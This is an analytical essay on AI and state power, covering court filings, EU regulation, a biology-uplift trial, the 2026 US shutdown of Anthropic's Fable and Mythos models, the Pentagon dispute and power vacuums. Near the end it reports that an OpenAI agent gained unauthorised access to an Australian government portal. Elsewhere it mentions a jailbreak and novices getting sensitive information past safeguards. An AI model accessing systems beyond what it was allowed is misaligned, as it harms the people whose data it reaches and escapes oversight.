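| Self-represented share of cases | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Docket entries per self-represented case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Complaints flagged as containing AI-written text | almost none | 18% (early 2026) |

A court's docket lists each motion, response, order or other event in a case as an entry, so the number of entries is a rough measure of the court's work. The average court had nearly twice as many self-represented cases as before, with 38 per cent more entries per case, so it handled 158 per cent more entries from these cases.

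The pattern of the increase in self-represented cases suggests that AI is a cause. The increase is concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. In all but six states, people filed more self-represented cases in fiscal year 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a change in one court's rules cannot explain the increase.

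Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, reached similar figures from 2.8 million filings, with the self-represented share rising to 22.3 per cent by the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. But AI may not explain all of the rise. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 6,400 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from about 4,150, so roughly 35 per cent of the later cases are additional. Cohen-Sasson's test of writing style flagged only about 14 per cent of complaints as AI-like, after allowing for false alarms. The test covered complaints written without a court form, in two of the categories where filings rose most.

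On these figures, detectable AI drafting accounts for less than half of the increase. The rest may have come from people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves, or something else may have encouraged people to sue. Neither study is presented as proof that AI caused the rise, and 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* notes that Shah and Levy's paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

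AI does not seem to have helped these plaintiffs win. The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61 per cent of them, compared with 54 per cent of the rest. The flagged complaints also came more often from people suing for the first time in the sample, so a few habitual litigants do not explain all of the increase.

### How courts and agencies cope

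An office that can handle 1,000 claims a month but receives 1,100 falls behind by 1,200 claims a year, and the delay keeps growing until someone adds staff or turns people away. Federal civil filings in fiscal year 2025 were about 14 per cent above their average before ChatGPT, an increase that could have started such a backlog. Yet Shah and Levy found that courts were resolving about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before the pandemic.

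The courts may have had some slack, or judges may be spending less time on each case. Delays could also appear later, since few of the newest and busiest cases have been running for long. So the measurements show that the courts have more work, but not yet that they are failing to cope with it.

Federal courts are also demanding places to sue, and they hear less than a tenth of American civil cases. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state and local courts, where fees are lower and the rules simpler, but they have no data on this.

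Some institutions can protect themselves much more easily than others. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023, after receiving about five times the usual number. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had the same problem when one scientist submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. In 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and refused any that AI had substantially written.

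Federal courts cannot stop accepting filings in this way, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that federal judges want courts to change how they manage cases instead of restricting access. Software, which helped to write the filings, could also sort and summarise them. But a court has to decide which parts of judging it may hand to a machine, while a plaintiff can use a chatbot today without anyone's permission.

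Hammond expects regulators to face something like a denial-of-service attack, in which a computer receives so many requests that it stops responding. So far the evidence comes mainly from courts, whose records are unusually complete. Tax offices, benefit agencies and drug regulators may be under similar pressure, but a rise in one country's federal lawsuits is not enough to show it.

### Laws that arrive late

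The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

Six days before that deadline, an amending law took effect that postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The main high-risk rules will therefore apply more than six and a half years after they were first proposed. If technology advanced at ten times its present speed, that period would bring as much change as about 67 years do at today's pace.

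The postponement was partly a political choice, which makes it weaker evidence that the EU cannot keep up. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, but European businesses had also lobbied for more time. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI had already taken effect in February 2025. The EU also passed the postponement about eight months after the Commission proposed it, far faster than it had passed the Act.

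Regulators can also act quickly when existing law gives them the power. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took the service offline there for about a month. Broad laws that name a harm, such as fraud or misuse of personal data, may therefore stay useful longer than detailed rules about a particular technology.

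Even a law passed on time has to be enforced. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that the AI Act sets duties according to possible harm without a theory of whether regulators can enforce them. A regulator can require a company to make its system transparent but lack the staff and tools to check whether it has. This gap between legal authority and the ability to use it is widest in poorer countries, which often have authority over systems designed by foreign companies and run on foreign infrastructure.

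### Weapons in fewer hands

Late regulation does limited harm when it concerns job applications, but it is much more dangerous when a technology allows a few people to kill millions. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

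Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that someone would use a weapon capable of devastating civilisation. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true.

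If one person in ten million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, that would be 800 people in a world of eight billion. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, eight would still succeed. A government can survive without preventing every murder, but it could not survive even a very low rate of these attacks.

Mustafa Suleyman makes the argument more concretely in *The Coming Wave*. He expects AI and synthetic biology to become cheap and widely available, and fears that governments will end up choosing between catastrophe and a surveillance state. Deterrence would offer little help, because the nuclear deterrence that Fearon describes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues depends on the attacker having cities to lose. A small group might have none and might never be identified.

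### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI gives beginners dangerous skills. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

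Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI got further through most of the steps and did somewhat better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit.

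So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results make a huge benefit from the models unlikely, but not a moderate one. The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. AI already seems to supply much of the knowledge a beginner lacks, but beginners still have to learn manual skills through practice. Laboratory equipment that carried out a model's instructions could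 remove much of the need for those skills.

Practical obstacles have stopped groups with more resources than these volunteers. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was wealthy and had trained scientists among its members, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. It killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hong and colleagues did not test people with this kind of training, who might gain more from AI than complete beginners would because they could recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

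Participants in the trial also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police. Each of those steps gives a government a chance to intervene without watching everyone. Bostrom's more extreme remedy is constant surveillance of the whole population, perhaps through devices that everyone has to wear. If that were the only way to prevent mass murder, a state would have to become far more powerful than it is now to protect its people from small groups.

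### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor between these two dangers, the "absent Leviathan" and the "despotic Leviathan". The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power.

A weaker state can mean less freedom, as Hammond's comparison of Switzerland with Afghanistan illustrates. Both are mountainous countries with strong local loyalties, but Switzerland's cantons share a working legal order, while weak government in Afghanistan created an opening for the Taliban.

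Technology can move a country towards either side. Industrial work brought large numbers of people together and made mass protest harder to suppress, and democratic governments adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. Bullock, Hammond and Krier expect AGI to require changes of a similar size, and they describe three ways it would change government from within.

Governments could use AGI to decide individual cases. Officials currently use software mainly to sort information and make predictions, but an AGI system could also weigh the evidence and reach a decision. The American tax authority, for example, audits many low-income workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich instead. But if many agencies used the same model, one flaw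 could produce the same wrong decision everywhere, and nobody can punish a machine for its mistakes.

AGI could also turn agencies into what administrative scholars call system-level bureaucracies, in which central software makes most decisions and few front-line officials remain. Such an agency would be faster and more consistent, but a handful of people could control it by controlling the software.

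The third channel is between citizens and government. People might have a "digital twin", an AI model of their preferences that comments on laws or even votes for them. Most people have no time to study every bill, so this could give them a greater say than they have now. But anyone who could tamper with the twins could fake public consent, and citizens might stop paying attention to politics altogether.

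### Governments that see more

There is a strong case that rapid technological advance will make states stronger. Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and AI makes observation much easier. A model can monitor every camera in a city at once, whereas police officers usually review recordings after a crime.

Hammond himself cites evidence that new technology can enlarge governments. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, as railways and the telegraph reached different parts of the country at different times. The bureaucracy grew as politicians in Washington became better able to monitor distant officials. If AI also makes monitoring easier, Hammond's theory could imply larger governments. He expects the opposite in liberal democracies because of their legal limits and slow adoption, which restrain China less.

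Evidence from China fits the stronger-state view. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. China's leaders also responded with tighter control of the internet after watching online movements help bring down governments in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011.

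A democracy could also enforce its laws more strictly than its citizens want. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose self-driving software rolled slowly through stop signs, a behavior it had learned from human drivers. Police officers usually ignore rolling stops on an empty road, but regulators could see that the software made them systematically. Bullock and colleagues point out that many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them selectively, so perfect enforcement could be oppressive unless legislatures rewrote the laws first.

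Citizens and companies would have AI too, and could use it to hide their activities from the state. A business could ask a model to design a network of subsidiaries that a tax inspector would need months to trace, and the tax office could use another model to trace it. Who wins will probably depend on who adopts new tools sooner. Engin and colleagues observe that private companies deploy AI readily while public bodies often lack the skills and equipment, which moves some of the work of governing away from institutions that answer to voters.

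Governments that buy the technology also need procedures for using it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe a trial in which a tax department used machine learning to find fraudulent firms. The model correctly identified suspicious firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department was slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear procedure for following up.

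## AI companies and the states that depend on them

Governments are learning to use AI, but a few private companies own the best models and much of the computing power that runs them. These companies may be starting to displace states, or their home governments may control them and through them gain power over everyone else. Several clashes between governments and AI companies in 2026 provide some evidence about who prevails.

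### A form of sovereignty

In the best-known argument about corporate power, a 2021 article for *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the world was entering a "technopolar moment", in which a handful of technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence. His summary of the article, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, points to the days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook, Twitter, PayPal, Stripe and Shopify removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network the rioters had used. He writes that Congress and the courts, by contrast, were powerless to respond.

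The companies acted faster than the government after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, but Facebook had no power to imprison the rioters whose accounts it could close. The House impeached Trump a week after the attack, although the Senate acquitted him, and federal prosecutors went on to charge more than 1,500 people.

Bremmer's other example is the Russian break-in to American government networks in 2020. The security company FireEye discovered it first. Bremmer credits Microsoft with finding it before the National Security Agency did, but his point still holds because FireEye was also a private company.

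In Krasner's terms, Bremmer is describing something like domestic and interdependence sovereignty. A platform decides what happens on its service and what crosses it, although no state recognises it as an equal. Bremmer says the main weakness of the comparison is that the servers, money and people behind cyberspace are all in territory that some state controls. The original article, as quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, also says that the companies "face constraints on their power to act".

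The idea that states are losing authority is older than the large internet companies. In *The Retreat of the State*, Susan Strange (1996) argued that authority increasingly belongs to whoever can bring about outcomes, which is often not a government. She thought governments' growing intervention in their citizens' lives hid their loss of authority. Her publisher, Cambridge University Press, lists mafias, international bureaucrats and the "Big Six" accounting firms among the authorities she studied. She also thought some authority had passed to impersonal markets, leaving nobody to carry out certain responsibilities of government. That is much closer to a power vacuum than anything in Bremmer's account, where a company has usually taken over.

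In 2002 American prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the accounting firms Strange had written about, for destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm collapsed within months, and Congress then created a board to oversee auditors. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm. Andersen had held real authority over how companies reported their finances, but only as long as the state allowed it.

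### From rivals to partners

Bremmer originally sketched three futures: companies displace governments, governments reassert control in a technological cold war, or state dominance gives way to an order led by technology firms. In 2025 he revised this argument in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, which describes a mixture instead. Companies became more powerful, but governments also blocked chip exports and spent heavily on domestic industry. Apple and Tesla depended on open markets and suffered, while Microsoft and Palantir prospered through their ties to Washington.

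Bremmer now worries most about state and corporate power merging. He describes a United States in which a few firms shape public policy, a China in which firms serve the Communist Party, and other countries caught between the two. In an extract published by The Living Library, he also extended his claim about sovereignty beyond digital space to "increasingly, the physical world".

His leading example is Elon Musk. Musk's company SpaceX supplied Ukraine with satellite internet after Russia invaded in 2022, then refused to extend the service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it to attack Russian ships. Musk later spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and received wide authority over the federal government.

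Two developments complicate Bremmer's argument. A 2023 contract gave the Pentagon more say over satellite service in Ukraine, which had depended heavily on Musk's goodwill. In June 2025, weeks after Bremmer's revision appeared, Musk fell out with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Musk lost his political influence within days, but SpaceX kept its contracts because no other supplier could do the same work.

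### What companies have and what they lack

| | States | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Control land and borders | Own sites that a government can seize or disconnect |
| Force | Have armies and police | Have none, though armed forces may rely on their products |
| Taxation | Can compel people to pay | Charge customers, who can leave if they have an alternative |
| Law | Can imprison people and dissolve companies | Can close accounts and refuse service |
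| Money | Can tax, borrow and issue currency | Can raise huge sums while investors expect a profit |

Companies come closest to matching states in financial resources. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* notes that commentators often call them "colossal" beside smaller countries. Many of these comparisons are misleading because they compare a company's market value, which is a stock of wealth, with a country's GDP, which is a year's output. Comparing annual spending is fairer.

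The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent $314 billion on its military in 2024 and the United States spent $997 billion. According to Windfall Trust's figures, capital spending by the five largest cloud-computing companies passed China's 2024 total in 2025 and will pass the American one in 2027.

Investment in AI companies does not buy the same kind of power as a state's military spending. A state can pay for an army for decades without earning anything from it, but investors will stop funding data centres that don't make a profit. The owners of data centres also depend on the local police and army to protect them.

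Companies have a clearer lead in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that companies' share of the computing performance in its database rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The largest system belonged to Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 AI chips. El Capitan, the US government's most powerful supercomputer, had less than a quarter of that system's performance.

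About 75 per cent of this computing power is in the United States, according to an estimate from the same incomplete database. By these figures, power is gathering in one country as well as moving from governments to companies. Company ownership matters less if the US government can tell the owners what to do.

### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model, and Fable 5, released three days earlier, was a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

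ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The Commerce Department had used export controls, which governments originally designed for goods such as weapons and machine tools. American rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Applying that principle to a chatbot with users all over the world let one department shut it down everywhere. Tech Policy Press considered the order important more as a possible precedent for AI exports than as a dispute about one company's safeguards.

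The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found it and that the government believed it gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, which can exploit software flaws unusually quickly. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so it is hard to judge who was right about the danger.

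The government prevailed. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases.

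OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies are sovereign in digital space. It also suggests that a government could stop a company early if it tried to outgrow the world economy, as in Davidson's calculation. But the American government depended on one company to find the flaw and another to fix it. Gold notes that the episode exposed the lack of a consistent framework for regulating AI. The state could stop a release but had no settled procedure for deciding when it should, a weakness in state capacity of the kind that worried Strange.

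### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over who decides how the armed forces may use a model. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks broke down in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a supplier on security grounds. He issued the formal decision on 3 March.

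The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

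The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a supplier that was open about its restrictions.

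The case was still in litigation in November. Seventeen former security officials had asked the full appeals court to reconsider it, arguing that Hegseth had made his decision first and found reasons for it afterwards. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

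Neither side got what it wanted from the other. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude and bar its contractors from using it in defence work, but this did not make Anthropic lift its restrictions. Anthropic lost business, and one surviving designation was enough to put its customers at legal risk. The dispute did not test the government's strongest power, which is the president's authority under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders.

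Anthropic's best protection against the Pentagon was a federal judge. So far the dispute has mostly been about which branch of the American government decides, and a company that needs one branch to protect it from another is not sovereign. The Pentagon remained interested in Mythos while excluding its maker. Hegseth would have had much less freedom to blacklist Anthropic if it had been the only supplier of a capability the armed forces could not do without.

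### Voluntary promises and enforceable rules

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The companies may have avoided a binding law by offering promises they can later abandon. But they also had reason to fear breaking those promises, because the government had switched off one company's best products that summer. An accord like this gives a president more discretion than a law would, because no statute limits what he can demand or for how long.

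The European Union has detailed AI law but no power over where the models come from. It has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

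These powers are substantial because few companies want to lose 450 million potential customers. But the Commission can only keep a model out of the EU market, so it could not have ordered Anthropic to keep Fable running for European hospitals in June. If a European regulator banned the best models while competitors elsewhere used them, European businesses would suffer much of the harm.

American companies can also ask their own government for help. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue, so Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a separate law on online platforms. Later that month the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner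 who had championed that law. Canada and the EU could each have stood up to a company alone, but they also faced pressure from the US government.

### States that have to rent

The June order interrupted service for foreign customers, who had no say in it. The Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (AM.ee, 2026) says that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the order had affected users in Britain as well as America and raised the question of technological sovereignty. Britain is better placed than most countries, as its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. That expertise gave Britain an early look at the model but did not prevent the shutdown.

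"AI sovereignty" usually means a country's ability to use and control AI without another country's permission. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, 2025) separates three questions about computing power: where the data centre is, which country's company runs it, and who made the chips. A data centre outside Paris might belong to Microsoft and use chips that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. It would be on French territory, but the American and Taiwanese governments could interfere with its supplies.

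Owning the building therefore solves only part of the problem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate committee that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

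It costs a country less to protect itself from interruptions than to build a leading model. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a day. Its staff can process 11,000 a day with a foreign model and 4,000 without one. The June shutdown lasted 12 working days. In that time, an office with no replacement would fall 72,000 claims behind, and it would need 72 working days to catch up once access returned. If the office kept an older model on its own computers, and staff could process 9,000 claims a day with it, they would fall 12,000 behind and catch up in 12 working days.

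In June many of Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to a competitor. A wider order covering every American model would be much worse for an office without its own copy of a model. Nobody can remotely switch off an open model that a government has downloaded and runs itself. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so they could be a decent backup. The government would still need imported chips to expand or replace its computers, and it would depend on someone else to release the next model.

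Catching up with the leaders costs far more. Narayan mentioned a British investment of £1.1 billion, or roughly $1.5 billion, in AI chips. The five largest cloud companies together spent that much every day and a half in 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in a 200,000-chip system owned by the American company xAI cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, £1.1 billion would buy about 43,000 chips, about a fifth of the number in xAI's system in early 2025.

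Smaller states might gain more by controlling something the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with ASML, which supplies chipmakers. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that America is no longer the only country able to use such chokepoints. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell's summary of their article, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitting that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. Most countries have no equivalent, and those that do may hesitate to use it. If the Dutch government cut off American chipmakers, ASML would lose some of its best customers.

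### An intrusion in Australia

A country that controls its own computers is still exposed to other people's AI. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and Australia learned of it late. Australia had not chosen to install the agent, so buying local chips or a local model would not have prevented the intrusion, though better security might have.

The developer of an AI agent may have the best record of what the agent did. A government that fails to detect an agent's intrusion has to wait for the developer to notice, investigate and decide whom to tell. Until then, officials cannot check what the agent saw or warn the people whose data might be affected.

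Large countries can also receive late warnings, so this is limited evidence that small states are especially exposed. Australia is weaker more in what it could do next. It could require AI companies to report intrusions within a fixed time and fine those with business in Australia that did not, but it would need the cooperation of the company or the American government to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving customers in every country simply by sending a letter.

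A reporting rule would probably help Australia more than a national model and cost far less. The rule would be stronger if several countries adopted it, because a company might accept losing Australia's market of 27 million people but not a dozen markets at once.

### Who is gaining power?

Anthropic switched off its best models within hours, and OpenAI restricted its new one on request. Their compliance suggests that companies are not displacing states, because a leading AI company should otherwise have been able to refuse its own government and carry on. China had shown similar control in November 2020, when its regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators.

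The events of 2026 better fit the view that a few states are gaining power through companies in their territory while other states lose it. The United States could interrupt a service in Britain that Britain could not restore. Canada gave up a tax because of American pressure, not because a company refused to pay.

This view is tentative because most of the evidence comes from one company and one government in a single year. Anthropic also had strong competitors, so officials could restrict it without leaving the country short of capable AI. SpaceX was much harder to punish because it had few competitors. A government that let one AI company become its only supplier could lose the control Washington had in June without any change in the law.

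The leading states may also lose leverage as they use it. Each shutdown gives customers a reason to keep a backup, buy from several countries or support a local supplier. China responded to American chip controls by investing heavily in its own chip industry. For the next few years, though, most governments will have few alternatives to American and Chinese models, and changing suppliers would often mean depending on the other country instead.

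An AI company that wanted to escape its government would have to move its staff, chips and data centres to another country. The United Arab Emirates has been eager to attract all three, and in 2025 it agreed with the United States on a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. But the campus needs American export licences for its chips, and any company that moved there would also have to obey the Emirati government.

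## How power vacuums open and who fills them

A country that rents its AI from a foreign company has lost some power, but it still has a government, so there is no power vacuum. Political scientists disagree about whose authority has to collapse before a vacuum opens, and the answer affects where AI might create one.

### Two definitions

In *Power Vacuums and Global Politics*, Kassab (2023) defines a vacuum as a territory with no legitimate state authority. Other states, terrorist networks, organised criminals and paramilitary groups may try to take control of it. Kassab's cases range from Afghanistan to the Arctic, where climate change has started a scramble for territory.

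Graefrath (2023), in *Power Vacuums in Great Power Politics*, defines a vacuum as a collapse of international authority, which can happen when a great power withdraws from a region or falls apart. This definition could apply if the United States ended its alliance with South Korea, even though South Korea would still have a very capable government. Kassab's definition covers a province that its own government has lost to gangs, whether or not a great power ever had authority there. Korea in 1945 fits both definitions, because Japan's surrender ended Japanese rule there and Korea had no national government to take over.

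Graefrath argues that great powers compete for a vacuum when they fear that an adversary could take control of it and shift the balance of power. He thinks that balance depends on material resources and geography, so great powers may ignore a poor and remote country. How they compete depends on how much is at stake and on whether the national government has collapsed too. They can send troops and rule directly, or send money and weapons to a local group they favour.

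Events after the Second World War illustrate both methods. Germany and Korea had no national government in 1945, so foreign troops occupied and ran them. Greece had a government, but it was fighting communist rebels. When Britain announced in February 1947 that it could no longer afford to support Greece, the United States took over Britain's role and sent money, weapons and advisers.

Graefrath tested his theory on the collapse of the German, Japanese and British empires, and then on every vacuum he identified between 1945 and 1989. Including every vacuum he identified guards against choosing only convenient cases, but for most of that period two superpowers each feared that the other would fill any vacuum it left. If AGI gave one country an overwhelming lead, no adversary could exploit a vacuum, so under the theory the leading country would have no reason to fill one.

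### When troops leave

Graefrath (2024) argues in *The false peril of great power retrenchment* that rivals get an opening only when a great power loses its authority in a place. That authority depends on the ability to use force there and on enough local acceptance, and neither necessarily requires soldiers on site. Politicians often warn, however, that a withdrawal will hand territory to a rival. President Biden said in 2022 that leaving the Middle East would create a vacuum for China, Russia or Iran to fill.

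He distinguishes four kinds of withdrawal. A great power "cuts back" if it removes some troops but keeps up its aid and diplomacy. President Nixon did this in South Korea, withdrawing about 20,000 troops while promising $3 billion in military assistance. A power "delegates" if it removes all its troops and relies on a friendly local government, as the Soviet Union did in Romania in 1958. A power "downsizes" if it reduces its troops, aid and diplomacy together. The United States did this in western Europe, where its average troop numbers fell from about 312,000 in the late 1980s to 109,000 in the late 1990s. A power "abandons" a place if it removes all its troops and ends its aid and diplomacy, as Britain did in India after 1947.

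Graefrath concludes that only abandonment regularly opens a vacuum, and that even then local states often resist whoever tries to move in. His evidence is suggestive, since he examines only one successful case each of cutting back, delegating and downsizing, and calls them "plausibility probes", preliminary to a proper test. He also argues that great powers delegate only when they are nearly certain it will work. If so, past successes are weak evidence of what happens when a government has to leave in a hurry. Even Romania is an imperfect success, since it stayed in the Soviet alliance but refused to join the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

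Afghanistan provides evidence on both sides. Soviet troops left in February 1989, but the government they had defended survived for three more years on Soviet money, fuel and weapons. Moscow stopped this aid at the start of 1992, and the government fell in April. Rival militias then fought over Kabul until the Taliban captured it in 1996. Losing its income damaged the government more than losing foreign troops, as Graefrath's argument suggests.

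In 2021, however, the American-backed government in Afghanistan collapsed before the last American troops had left. No rival great power took over. Graefrath's measure counts what rivals gain, so it would show a small loss for the United States, but it leaves out what happened to Afghans.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb ruled most of India when he died in 1707. Over the following decades his successors fought over the throne, a Persian army sacked Delhi, and provincial governors became independent in practice. The governors of Bengal, known as nawabs, still professed loyalty to the emperor but passed power to their own relatives.

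The emperor's authority over Bengal had largely collapsed, but the nawabs governed it, with efficient tax collection and their own courts and army. The English East India Company, a trading company with a royal charter, took over this working government by allying with people inside it. In 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, conspired with the nawab's bankers and one of his generals, Mir Jafar. Clive's 3,000 men then won the battle of Plassey against an army of perhaps 50,000, most of which did not fight, and the Company made Mir Jafar nawab.

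The Company now had influence but not yet a secure income. In 1764 it defeated a coalition that included the emperor, Shah Alam II. The next year he granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect revenue in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian.

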